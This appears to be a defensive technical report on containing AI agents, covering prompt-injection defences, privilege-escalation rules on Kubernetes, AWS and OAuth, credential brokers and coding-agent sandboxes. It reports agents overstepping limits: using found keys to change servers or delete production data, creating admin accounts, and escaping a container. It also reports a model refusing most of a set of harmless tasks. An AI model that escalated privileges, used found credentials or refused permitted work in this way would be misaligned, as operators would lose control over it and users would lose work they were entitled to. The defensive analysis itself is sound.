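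### Security, task success and overhead

Among the benchmarks in the table, AgentDojo and ASB measure whether hidden instructions can steer an agent. MultiAgentDojo, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, is a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the tools. API-Bank tests whether agents call the right tools with the right arguments. In AssetOpsBench, a coordinator and four specialist agents carry out multi-step work in managing industrial equipment.

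| System | Successful attacks | Task success | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | AgentDojo: 39.1% → 0% | API-Bank: 70% → 75% with one tool, 79% → 71% with two, 63% → 68% with three or more | 9–13 seconds a task, compared with 10–16 without it |
| Progent | AgentDojo: 39.9% → 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% → 3.9% | Roughly unchanged on both | 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo need approval |
| CaMeL, with no policies set | MultiAgentDojo: 12.9% → 0.2% | AssetOpsBench: down 21.6 points on average, and 13.4 for the two strongest models | Developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance |

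Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so its 0%, though it looks best, doesn't show how useful the system was on the same tests. One of SEAgent's four policies blocks any moderately sensitive change that follows from unfiltered outside content. That policy might stop an agent carrying out Alice's to-do list from posting the summary, depending on the labels. On API-Bank, it blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia first.

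The table's API-Bank figures also come from runs without the memory component that SEAgent needs for longer conversations. With memory switched on, average task success fell from 73% to 68%, and tasks with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. The policy check itself took 3 to 6 milliseconds in another test.

CaMeL lowers performance mainly because it plans before the agent has seen any data. If a search result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. Stronger models write plans that cover more of these situations, which probably explains why their performance drops less. Separate channels between agents lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average and eliminated the remaining attacks.

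These figures are weaker evidence about the newest models. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for their main results. In the MultiAgentDojo tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, compared with 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 on GPT-5.5. Because so few attacks on the strongest models succeeded, the benchmark cannot measure how much an outside check adds to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because large-scale tests with attackers who adapt their methods have broken every leading model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

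### When the attacker supplies a value

Ji and colleagues found a request that CaMeL without policies handles badly. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, and says her ID is in a recent message. The agent plans to read the message and grant access to the ID in it. If an attacker has added text giving a different ID, the agent still follows its plan and grants access to the wrong person.

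The other designs could stop this, but they could also block genuine messages. Conflux would refuse if its records listed the attacker as an author of the message, because the attacker has no right to grant access to the house. It would also refuse a genuine message from the daughter unless she could grant access herself. SEAgent would probably block both messages if the message tool had the label for unfiltered outside content.

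Progent might do no better than CaMeL. Its first policy may have to allow any ID because nobody knows the right one yet. An update that restricts the policy to the ID in the message removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval even if the ID is the attacker's. The solver can show that the new policy is narrower, but not that it allows the right ID.

The missing fact is which ID belongs to the daughter. A rule that accepted only IDs from a list of family members would solve the problem, but someone has to maintain that list, and the attacker must not be able to add to it.

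### Browsers and shells

Rules on tool calls work best when each tool has one purpose. An email tool takes a recipient and a message, and a rule can restrict either of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that look at a screen and click on it, where the arguments are just a pair of coordinates. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen, so a rule about coordinates would be useless.

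"CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too" adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. When the plan needs information from the screen, a second model looks at the screen and supplies it. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on the AgentDojo benchmark. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in desktop applications, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

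Attackers could still influence which branch of its plan the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They expect any defence against it to work only some of the time, because a model has to judge what is on the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan called for closing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

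For browsers, a better place to check permissions may be the messages the browser sends to websites. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies rules to these messages. Posting a comment, for example, produces a recognisable message however the agent clicked. The websites' developers have to explain what their messages mean, and Foerster and colleagues note that desktop applications have no equivalent messages to check.

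A shell, which runs typed commands, creates the same problem in text because it is a single tool whose argument can be an entire program. If a rule lets a coding agent run a project's tests, the agent can also run anything it has written into the test files. Banning particular commands is weak protection because an agent can usually achieve the same effect in many other ways. The benchmarks in the table mostly use tools with narrower purposes, so good results on them do not show that similar rules would contain a shell.

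An organisation can instead check what a command does, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Anderson's monitor worked at this level, and so do sandboxes. But the purpose of an action is hard to see at this level. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an attacker can send sensitive data in a plausible message. It recommends combining a sandbox with checks on tool calls, because those checks can take into account where the data came from.

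### Harm that the rules allow

Some harmful actions are within everyone's permissions. Conflux does not prevent an attacker from using authority they already hold. Permission to make payments also does not ensure that the amount or recipient is right, so an organisation needs further rules on those arguments.

Progent has a similar limit. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel and a misleading listing persuades it to choose a worse one, a policy that permits the task also permits the bad choice. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from AgentDojo before testing, so the 1.0% does not include them.

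An agent can also exceed its task without any attacker, as did the agent that an administrator asked to correct a typing error, which then found a key and changed a server. Conflux would allow the change if only the administrator had influenced it, and SEAgent would allow it unless the path matched a policy. Progent would block it if the model that wrote the policy had left out the server tool. CaMeL's planner never sees the contents of files, so it could not decide halfway through to use a key it had found. But CaMeL's basic design would not stop a planner that decided at the start to look for keys.

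These are predictions based on how the systems work. AgentDojo and ASB measure attacks by outsiders, not what agents do on their own initiative. Siren's scenarios, which tempt an agent with no attacker involved, would be a better test of these predictions.

The most serious action an agent is authorised to take is often a change to permissions. Progent's solver would detect a proposal to widen Progent's own policy, but not an agent using a permitted tool to give its account a more powerful role in a cloud service, because that changes what the account can do without changing Progent's rules.

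## Rules that stop an identity from granting itself more

A cloud service can stop an agent from giving its own account a more powerful role, because the service processes the change and can reject it or limit its effect. Several widely used systems already do one or the other.

The principle behind them is that a change made by an identity may keep or reduce that identity's authority but never widen it. Write A₀ for everything the identity can do at the start, and A₁, A₂ and so on for what it can do after each change it makes. The rule requires

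A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

so no sequence of changes can give the identity anything it lacked at the start. Progent's solver applies the same test to proposed policies. Nobody has to search for dangerous combinations of changes, which is fortunate because no algorithm can do that for every system.

A permission ceiling is a looser form of the rule. It sets the most that an identity can do, whatever further permissions anyone grants it. Suppose an agent's ceiling consists of reading code and deploying it to staging, a test copy of the live service. The agent's current role permits both. The agent then gets a new role, perhaps by assigning it to itself, that adds deployment to production. If C is the ceiling and G is everything the agent's roles grant, its effective permissions are the intersection of the two:

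C = {read, deploy to staging}

G = {read, deploy to staging, deploy to production}

C ∩ G = {read, deploy to staging}

The agent's new role includes permission to deploy to production, but the agent still cannot deploy there because its ceiling excludes production. The permission is worth removing anyway, since it would take effect if somebody later raised the ceiling. If the agent had started with read-only permission, it could have used a new role to gain staging deployment, because the ceiling allows any permission within its limit. The ceiling also stops working if the agent can edit it.

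### Linux: starting another program

Linux programs normally run with the rights of the user who started them, but a few run with more. The program for changing a password, for instance, has to write to a file that ordinary users cannot edit, so Linux runs it with the administrator's rights. An agent that finds a flaw in such a program may be able to use those rights for something else.

A Linux process, meaning a running program, can set a flag called no_new_privs to stop itself from gaining privileges when it starts another program. The new program still runs, but starting it cannot give the process any privilege that it could not have used otherwise. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the flag, every program it then starts inherits it, and nothing can unset it. A harness could set the flag just before it starts an agent's shell,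 so that it covers every command the agent runs there.

The flag blocks only privileges gained by starting a program. A process that already has enough privilege can still switch to another user's identity, so the flag does little to restrict an agent that runs as administrator from the beginning. Even with the flag set, a process can also receive open files from another process that has access to them.

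The flag may also prevent some Linux security modules from tightening restrictions on a program when it starts, according to the Linux kernel documentation. But ordinary users must set the flag before they can install seccomp filters, which many sandboxes use to limit the system calls a program can make. These filters stay in place when a process starts another program, so without the flag, a user could use them to change how a privileged program behaves.

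### Kubernetes: writing a new role

Kubernetes runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines. Its roles are lists of permissions, and a binding gives a role to users, groups or service accounts, which are identities for programs. It seems that an agent that is allowed to create both roles and bindings could gain full control by writing a role that contains every permission and binding it to its own account.

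According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, users can create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, and a binding only if they already hold every permission in the role it refers to. They must hold these permissions at the same scope or wider, so somebody who can read secrets in only one namespace (a subdivision of a cluster) cannot create a role for reading them across the whole cluster. Kubernetes checks each request when it receives it and rejects any that break these rules.

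Kubernetes documents two exceptions, both of them special permissions. Someone with the "escalate" permission can add permissions they lack to a role, and someone with the "bind" permission for a role can grant that role without holding the permissions it contains. In one example from Kubernetes, a user may grant others the standard administrator, editor and viewer roles within one namespace. Kubernetes checks which role the user grants but not who receives it, so an agent with the same permission could grant those roles to its own account. Anyone auditing agents on Kubernetes should look for these two permissions first.

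A new cluster needs an exception to these rules because its first user has to grant permissions that no one yet holds through a role. That user works with a credential from a built-in group of superusers. An agent that later obtained this credential would have superuser access without needing to escalate its privileges.

Because Kubernetes makes the check only when somebody changes a role or binding, a role can grow without triggering it. If an administrator writes a wildcard instead of a list of resources, the role also covers any resource type added to the cluster later. Kubernetes also restores missing permissions to its default roles every time its server starts, including any that an administrator removed to restrain an agent, unless the administrator has turned this feature off for that role.

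### AWS: limiting what a policy can grant

Kubernetes refuses excessive grants, whereas the cloud platform AWS can allow them but limit their effect. AWS gives an identity permissions through policies. An administrator can also attach a permissions boundary, which limits what those policies can grant. AWS checks both whenever the identity makes a request.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary limits her to three services, for storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only policy lets her create new users, which is outside the boundary. She therefore can't do anything, because the boundary blocks the one permission her policy grants and doesn't itself grant access to the three services.

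The main exception is a policy attached to a resource, such as a storage area or a stored secret, that names who may use it. Within one AWS account, such a policy can give a user access that the user's boundary leaves out. It can do the same for a single session of a role, an identity that people and programs take on temporarily. If the policy names the role as a whole, the boundary does apply.

An explicit prohibition in the boundary overrides any permission granted by a resource's policy. In AWS's example, a user called Nikhil has a boundary that forbids access to a company's logs and does not mention its stored secrets. If somebody edits the policies on both resources to give Nikhil access, he can read the secret but not the logs. A company that wants to keep an agent out of production should therefore prohibit access to production explicitly in the boundary. Otherwise, an agent whose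 boundary lets it edit a resource's policy might be able to name itself in that policy and gain access the boundary doesn't allow.

AWS says that boundaries are mostly used to limit the roles that developers create. An agent that sets up cloud services is in a similar position, because it may need to create identities for the programs it deploys. In the guide's longest example, an administrator called María lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang's own boundary allows this only if he gives each new user a particular boundary that María wrote. It also prevents him from editing either boundary policy or removing a boundary from anyone. When Zhang forgets María's instructions and tries to create a user for Nikhil without a boundary, AWS refuses, even though Zhang has a policy that appears to give him complete control over users and permissions.

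But this arrangement doesn't follow the strict principle, because Zhang can create users with access to storage that he cannot use himself, and can create keys for them. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting Zhang with that storage. In Kubernetes, Zhang would normally have needed the storage permission before he could give it to anyone. Under the AWS design, an auditor working out what an agent can reach has to count the agent's own permissions and any it could give to the identities it creates, up to their boundary.

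### OAuth: refreshing a token

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account elsewhere without handing over the password. The application receives an access token with a scope. It may also receive a refresh token, which usually lasts longer and lets it get new access tokens. An agent that works on someone's calendar for several days might refresh its access many times without the user present.

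*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) prohibits an application from using a token refresh to request any scope that the user did not originally grant. The authorisation server, which issues the tokens, must validate each refresh request. If the application names no scope, the server treats the request as one for the original scope. The server may also replace the refresh token, but the replacement must have the same scope as the one the application presented.

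An application can request a narrower scope when it refreshes an OAuth token, but the reduction need not last. In a 2024 exchange on the OAuth working group's mailing list, *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a participant described how the scope can return to the original at a later refresh. Another participant pointed out that Curity, which makes authorisation software, applies the reduction to all later tokens. Under the usual reading of OAuth, the original scope remains the ceiling, so a harness cannot rely on a narrower refresh to restrict an agent that keeps the refresh token. Curity's approach is closer to the strict principle that an identity does not regain authority it has given up.

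Under the rule, an application can still start again and ask the user for a broader grant. The rule also offers little protection if the user has given the application their username and password, which one form of OAuth allows. Hardt warns that the application can then obtain tokens with a broader scope than the user wanted, because the user does not control the authorisation step.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

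An agent that starts a sub-agent grants it authority, so the same principle can apply between agents. Attenuation means passing on no more authority than one has. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* recommends limiting delegated authority to what its purpose requires, and warns that authority may otherwise expand as it moves through a system.

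Suppose a coordinating agent can read and edit a company's support tickets and deploy code to staging. It asks a triage agent to sort the tickets, and the triage agent asks a third agent to summarise them. The table shows what each agent can do if each one narrows its token before passing it on, and what changes if the triage agent does not.

| Agent | Every step narrows the token | The triage agent passes on its full token |
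|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read tickets, edit tickets, deploy to staging | Read tickets, edit tickets, deploy to staging |
| Triage agent | Read tickets, edit tickets | Read tickets, edit tickets |
| Summariser | Read tickets | Read tickets, edit tickets |

Suppose a customer's ticket contains an instruction to close all the others, and the summariser follows it. The ticket system rejects the request if the summariser uses the narrower token, but closes the tickets if it uses the triage agent's token. In the second case, the log attributes the closures to the triage agent because the ticket system received only that agent's token.

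The triage agent followed the rule of attenuation, which allows an agent to pass on authority equal to its own. The rule guarantees only that the summariser cannot deploy code, because the triage agent lacked that right. If the coordinator had also passed on its full token, the summariser could have deployed to staging as well. A chain of delegation needs least privilege at every step, because each agent's authority limits what later agents can receive.

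An agent can get a narrower token by requesting one from an authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard request for this. The triage agent would send the server its current token and request a new one that only permits reading tickets. It could also send a token that identifies the summariser as the agent that will act. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token, which may expire much sooner than the old one. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

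The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, a service that receives the token can't distinguish the summariser from the user. Under delegation, the token names both the user and the summariser, and can also list the earlier agents in the chain. Delegation gives investigators a much better record and lets a service set separate rules for the agent and the user.

However, Jones and colleagues let the server set how much authority the new token has. The standard permits a narrower token but doesn't require one, so a badly configured server could issue a broader one. Services that follow the standard must also ignore the earlier agents in the list when they decide whether to allow an action, so they cannot refuse a request because one of those agents lacked permission. Conflux has the opposite rule, under which everyone who influenced an action must have permission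 for it.

A request can also ask for more than the agent intends. If it names several services and several scopes, it asks for every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read tickets and write code might name both services and both operations in one request:

{read, write} × {tickets, code} = {read tickets, write tickets, read code, write code}

The agent needed two of these four permissions. It could have avoided the others by requesting two separate tokens.

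Another design lets the holder of a token narrow it without contacting a server. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, work this way. Each token contains a list of restrictions and a code that the service can check. The service computes the first code from a secret key K and the token's identifier, using a function H that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Each new restriction then produces a new code from the previous one:

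t₀ = H(K, identifier)

t₁ = H(t₀, "tickets only")

t₂ = H(t₁, "read only")

The coordinator holds t₀, computes t₁ and gives the triage agent a token with that code. The triage agent computes t₂ for the summariser in the same way. The summariser could add another restriction by continuing the chain, but it can't remove "read only", because it would need t₁ and can't work that out from t₂. If it deletes "read only" from the list, the service will compute a different code from the one in the token and reject the token.

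This makes narrowing easy enough to do at every handoff but does not require it, so the triage agent could still pass on t₁ unchanged. The summariser could also escape its restriction if it found the triage agent's token in a shared folder.

### Standards for agent identity

These mechanisms depend on reliably identifying which agent is acting and for whom. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft concept paper on this in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

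In a blog post of 27 August, NIST argued that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it, and that existing methods of delegating access can serve many uses of agents. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Neither post is a finished standard.

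Chains of agents are the least settled part. According to WorkOS, which sells login and authorisation software, the concept paper leaves open what should happen when one agent starts a second that calls a third. WorkOS expects more concrete designs from a demonstration project that NIST's cybersecurity centre plans to run.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, address parts of this problem. McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across different kinds of token. The April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, aims to provide one. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) find that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and checking a delegation path over several exchanges. Their June draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains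 for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines six options, which differ in how much of the path they disclose and whether they only declare the path or also verify it.

Both documents are individual drafts, which authors can submit without IETF endorsement. IETF drafts expire unless someone renews or replaces them. The April version of McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June version of the other expires on 17 December. A verified path would help a service identify which agent passed on too much, but the organisation running the authorisation server would have to make sure each new token was narrower than the last.

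### When an agent picks up another identity

A ceiling applies to one identity, and an agent can sometimes use more than one. Suppose the agent from the first example, with its ceiling of reading and staging deployment, finds the password of an account that deploys to production. When the agent logs in with that password, the service sees the other account and applies that account's ceiling. If C₁ and G₁ are the ceiling and grants of the agent's own account, and C₂ and G₂ are those of the other, the agent can now do

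(C₁ ∩ G₁) ∪ (C₂ ∩ G₂) = {read, deploy to staging} ∪ {deploy to production}

Each ceiling has worked as intended, but the agent can still deploy to production. None of the four platform rules prevents this, and agents took this route in several of the recorded cases. To prevent the April 2026 deletion of production data, for example, a ceiling would have had to cover the account behind the token the agent found, not just the agent's own account.

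Some permissions let an agent act as another identity without finding a password. The standard editor role in Kubernetes cannot view or change roles, but it can read stored secrets and start programs under any service account in its namespace. An agent with this role can therefore use the permissions of every service account there, and an administrator who checks only who can edit permissions would miss this. Kubernetes leaves secrets out of its standard viewer role to prevent the same kind of escalation. An administrator who has to give an agent the editor role can limit the damage by putting the agent in a namespace with no powerful service accounts.

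AWS's example has a similar weakness. Zhang can reset passwords and create keys for any user except María, whom the policy excludes by name. If the company had a second administrator and nobody added that person to the exclusion list, Zhang could take over the account. An organisation adapting this example for an agent would have to keep that list up to date.

What an agent can do with an OAuth token it finds depends on the type of token. The authorisation server must record which application each refresh token belongs to and check this whenever it can verify the application's identity, so a stolen refresh token may be useless to another agent. But Hardt's specification includes no way for a service to check that an access token belongs to the application presenting it, so anyone who obtains one can generally use it until it expires.

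Sharing one identity among many agents also weakens ceilings, because the ceiling has to be high enough for the agent that needs the most authority, and every other agent gets the same authority. OpenAI's sandboxes had this problem with their shared package-service login. It can happen by default in Kubernetes, where programs in the same namespace share a service account unless they specify another. Kubernetes recommends a separate service account for each application, although this takes more work to administer.

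A ceiling that covers a whole group of identities closes some of this gap. AWS lets an organisation set a ceiling on an entire account, and it applies to requests from every user and role in that account. A company could keep its agents in a separate account with a ceiling that excludes production. If an agent found the key of another user in that account, the ceiling would still apply. It would not apply to a key for a different account or for another company's service, so the company also has to keep those keys where agents cannot read them.

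## Keeping credentials and settings out of the agent's reach

A permission ceiling limits only one account, so an agent that finds another account's key can get around it. Whoever runs the agent has to protect both the credentials of other accounts and the settings that define the agent's own limits.

Keys are often easy to find. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. In a 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help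 search for secrets.

Giving each credential a narrow scope reduces the harm an agent can do with it, but Anthropic decided not to rely on this for Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. In the first design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction only had to persuade Claude to read them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", while Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic therefore moved the credentials out of the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

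### How a credential broker works

A credential broker holds secrets and makes authenticated calls on the agent's behalf. For example, if an agent needs to send a request to a paid online service that requires the company's key, the broker keeps the key and sends the request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that runs as a separate program on the agent's machine.

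1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so the agent cannot claim to be a different one.
2. The agent asks to make a certain kind of call. It refers to the key by a label and states the destination and the format of the request.
3. The broker compares this with its policy and can refuse, ask for further approval or return a handle. The handle is a reference that works only in this session, for a limited time and number of calls.
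4. The agent sends the handle and the content of its request, with a new sequence number.
5. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that the message does not repeat an earlier one, and that the destination, size and format match what it approved. Only then does it add the key and send the request. It removes any credentials from the reply before the agent sees it.
6. The broker records the call in a log designed to reveal later changes.

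An injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never has it. The handle is useless outside its session. For remote logins, CapSeal checks the remote machine's identity, then runs the approved command itself.

Existing tools can often work with a broker unchanged. In the design described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the key. The real key is added to the request at the network boundary, and only if the destination is on an approved list. This works for most command-line tools that send their key in a web request. Keeping a key in a vault and then copying it into the agent's environment is much less secure because, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns, agent-written code can still read the key. In the set-up OpenAI recommends to developers, one key stays readable inside the developer's sandbox, but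 it only permits connecting that environment to OpenAI's service.

A broker is of little use if the agent can find another copy of the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three ways to stop tools from bypassing a gateway that checks their calls. The weakest is to scan the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep every long-lived secret on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use.

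The agent can still send the broker harmful requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a credential proxy for agents in healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy, though not read its keys. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that a valid OAuth token with the right scope does not stop someone from steering the agent to the wrong target. In the April 2026 deletion of production data, a broker could have kept the agent from finding the token, but it would still have carried out the request if its rules had allowed deletions in production. A broker therefore needs rules on recipients, amounts and resources, just as other permission checks do.

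Putting many secrets in one broker also makes it a valuable target. CapSeal assumes that no attacker has administrator control of the machine it runs on, which would have been false on several machines in July. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the broker's sensitive work into a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine. Running the broker on a separate machine would also help.

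### Short-lived and holder-bound tokens

Some agents need to hold a token themselves. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use.

A short-lived token stops working at a set time, even if nobody notices it was stolen. This prevents anyone from reusing an expired token found in a log or another agent's notes, but a thief can still use the token before it expires.

A holder-bound token works only for someone who can also use a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. The application creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking its signatures, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. The application then signs a new proof for every request, containing the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a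 fingerprint of the token. A service rejects the request if the signature does not match the key tied to the token.

With this protection, the other agents could not have used the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted to the July message board unless they also had the private keys.

Holder-binding does little to restrict an agent that can itself use the private key. Fett and colleagues point out that malicious code inside an application can sign requests even if it cannot copy the key. The code can also prepare proofs for later use elsewhere, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value.

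Ganesan proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, controlled by a program outside the agent. That program would sign only for processes it had started and for actions a person had authorised in advance. The harness would supply the destination from the live connection, so the model could not get a signature for one site and use it at another. Ganesan has not yet fully implemented the proposal.

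Tokens can also specify the service they are for. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends limiting each token to one service or a small set of services, and to the actions required.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Copying the key | Any request the broker accepts |
| Short life | Use after the token expires | Use before then |
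| Binding to a holder's key | Use by someone who has only the token | Use by code that can get the holder's key to sign |
| Restriction to one service | Use of the token at other services | Misuse at that service |

### One hour compared with one year

A one-year key lasts 8,760 times as long as a one-hour token, but the difference in exposure also depends on how quickly somebody notices a theft. If L is the credential's remaining life and D is the time until someone revokes it, then

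time available to the thief = min(L, D)

UK AISI discovered its agents' behaviour after three days. If a theft took that long to discover, the thief could use a newly issued one-year key for 72 hours but a newly issued one-hour token for only one hour, so the short-lived token would reduce the exposure by a factor of 72. The reduction reaches the full factor of 8,760 only if nobody notices the theft for a year.

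Short lives also reduce the number of working credentials that an agent might find. Suppose an organisation issues 1,000 tokens a day, one for each task. The average number valid at any moment is the rate of issue multiplied by the lifetime:

One hour: 1,000 × 1/24 ≈ 42

One year: 1,000 × 365 = 365,000

An agent searching last month's logs would find only expired tokens in the first case, and mostly working ones in the second.

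An agent can escalate its privileges before a one-hour token expires. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents obtained an administrator token for Artifactory at 20:15 and had used it to create two administrator accounts by 20:37. Both accounts would have remained even if the token had expired after an hour. In July, agents got low-level tokens from Artifactory that were valid for a year. Expiry dates could not limit the agents that held Artifactory's stolen signing key.

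A short-lived token must not allow actions that create longer-lasting access, such as making accounts or keys, changing roles or reading stored secrets. A permission ceiling can enforce this. Only the broker should be able to renew the token, because an agent that can renew its own token may keep its access indefinitely. Each agent also needs its own credential. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among agents makes revocation slow and incomplete.

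### Settings outside the area the agent can write to

A coding agent has to edit files to do its work, and the files that limit it may be in the same folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict the shell commands Claude runs. Even in folders where those commands can write, the sandbox stops them from editing the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and code. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command that edited these files could grant itself permissions or add a tool server that runs outside the sandbox.

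The protected files include the permission settings, the list of tool servers, and scripts that run automatically, such as those run by a shell when it starts or by the version-control program Git. If an agent could edit these scripts, its code might run later outside the sandbox, with all of the user's rights. On Linux, the sandbox also blocks the creation of any protected settings files that are missing. Users cannot exempt individual files, though they can turn off file isolation altogether.

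Claude Code combines settings from the user, the project and the organisation. Any of these can block commands from reading a credential, but none can remove a block that another has added. This is the same principle as the rule that changes may only narrow an identity's authority. A project's settings also cannot turn off file isolation, which matters because a stranger may have written them. However, they can exempt particular commands from the sandbox unless an administrator has made it mandatory.

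Network rules need the same protection. Claude Code's sandbox sends connections through a proxy that runs outside it and checks each destination against a list of approved sites. A command that could edit this list could approve any site.

An agent that can edit logs can hide how it got access. Anthropic keeps the log of each Managed Agents session outside the sandbox and the harness. In Ganesan's design, the program that signs requests also writes the log, and it links each entry to the previous one so that deletions can be detected. An administrator could still stop the program, but this would leave a visible gap in the log. The program can record only actions that use a credential, so the harness, which Ganesan trusts less, would have to record file edits.

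### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The table compares the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Claude Code entries reflect its documentation in October 2026. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June, except the entry on what Codex can read, which comes from OpenAI's account of its Windows sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a user's machine |
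|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The working folder and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Most of the computer, including credential files | Files almost anywhere |
| Network access | No approved sites at first; a new site needs approval | Off |
| Read-only areas inside the writable folders | Settings, tool-server lists, start-up scripts and Git's automatic scripts, among others | Codex's settings folders and the whole Git folder |

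Broad read access is the weakest default in both products. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users must name each one they want to block or, in many cases, replace with a placeholder that commands receive instead. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a Codex profile that blocks files ending in ".env", which often contain secrets. The cloud version of Codex avoids the problem by making configured secrets available during environment setup and removing them before the agent starts.

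The network limits reduce the danger, because a command that reads a user's key has no easy way to send it to an outsider. Anthropic recommends combining them with file limits, because a compromised agent could otherwise alter another part of the system that does have network access.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. To confine all of these together, a user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar outer sandbox.

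Two other defaults make this sandbox easier to use but less reliable. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the mode, the retry may need approval from a person, approval from a second model, or no approval. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

### Services a sandbox can reach

A service outside the sandbox uses its own permissions and network connections when it handles an agent's request. The agent can therefore do anything the service will do for it, even if the sandbox blocks the agent from doing it directly. Artifactory gave OpenAI's agents a route to the internet this way.

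Ordinary development machines have similar gaps. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to the control channel of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives them access to the whole machine. Approving a large site such as GitHub may let an agent send data out through it. Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks a connection based on the site name the command supplies, without inspecting the encrypted traffic, so sandboxed code may be able to reach unapproved sites.

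To work out an agent's reachable authority, an auditor therefore has to list every service the agent can reach, including any credential broker, and record what each service can do and which requests it accepts from the agent.

### OpenAI's redesign after July

OpenAI's August report describes a new design for its research systems, based on the assumption that agents may take over an individual service, machine or workload (a program or group of agents running a task).

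High-risk model code must run in virtual machines. A container normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, while a virtual machine has its own. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container and take full control of its host. A virtual machine makes this harder, because a flaw in its kernel does not by itself give control of the host.

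Two layers limit network access, one at the sandbox and one across the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new routes out. These controls would address the connections that agents created on 19 July, which may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

Besides removing Artifactory, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can still reach. These workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. They can get web content only as stored copies supplied by a dedicated service. Other research workloads can fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the use.

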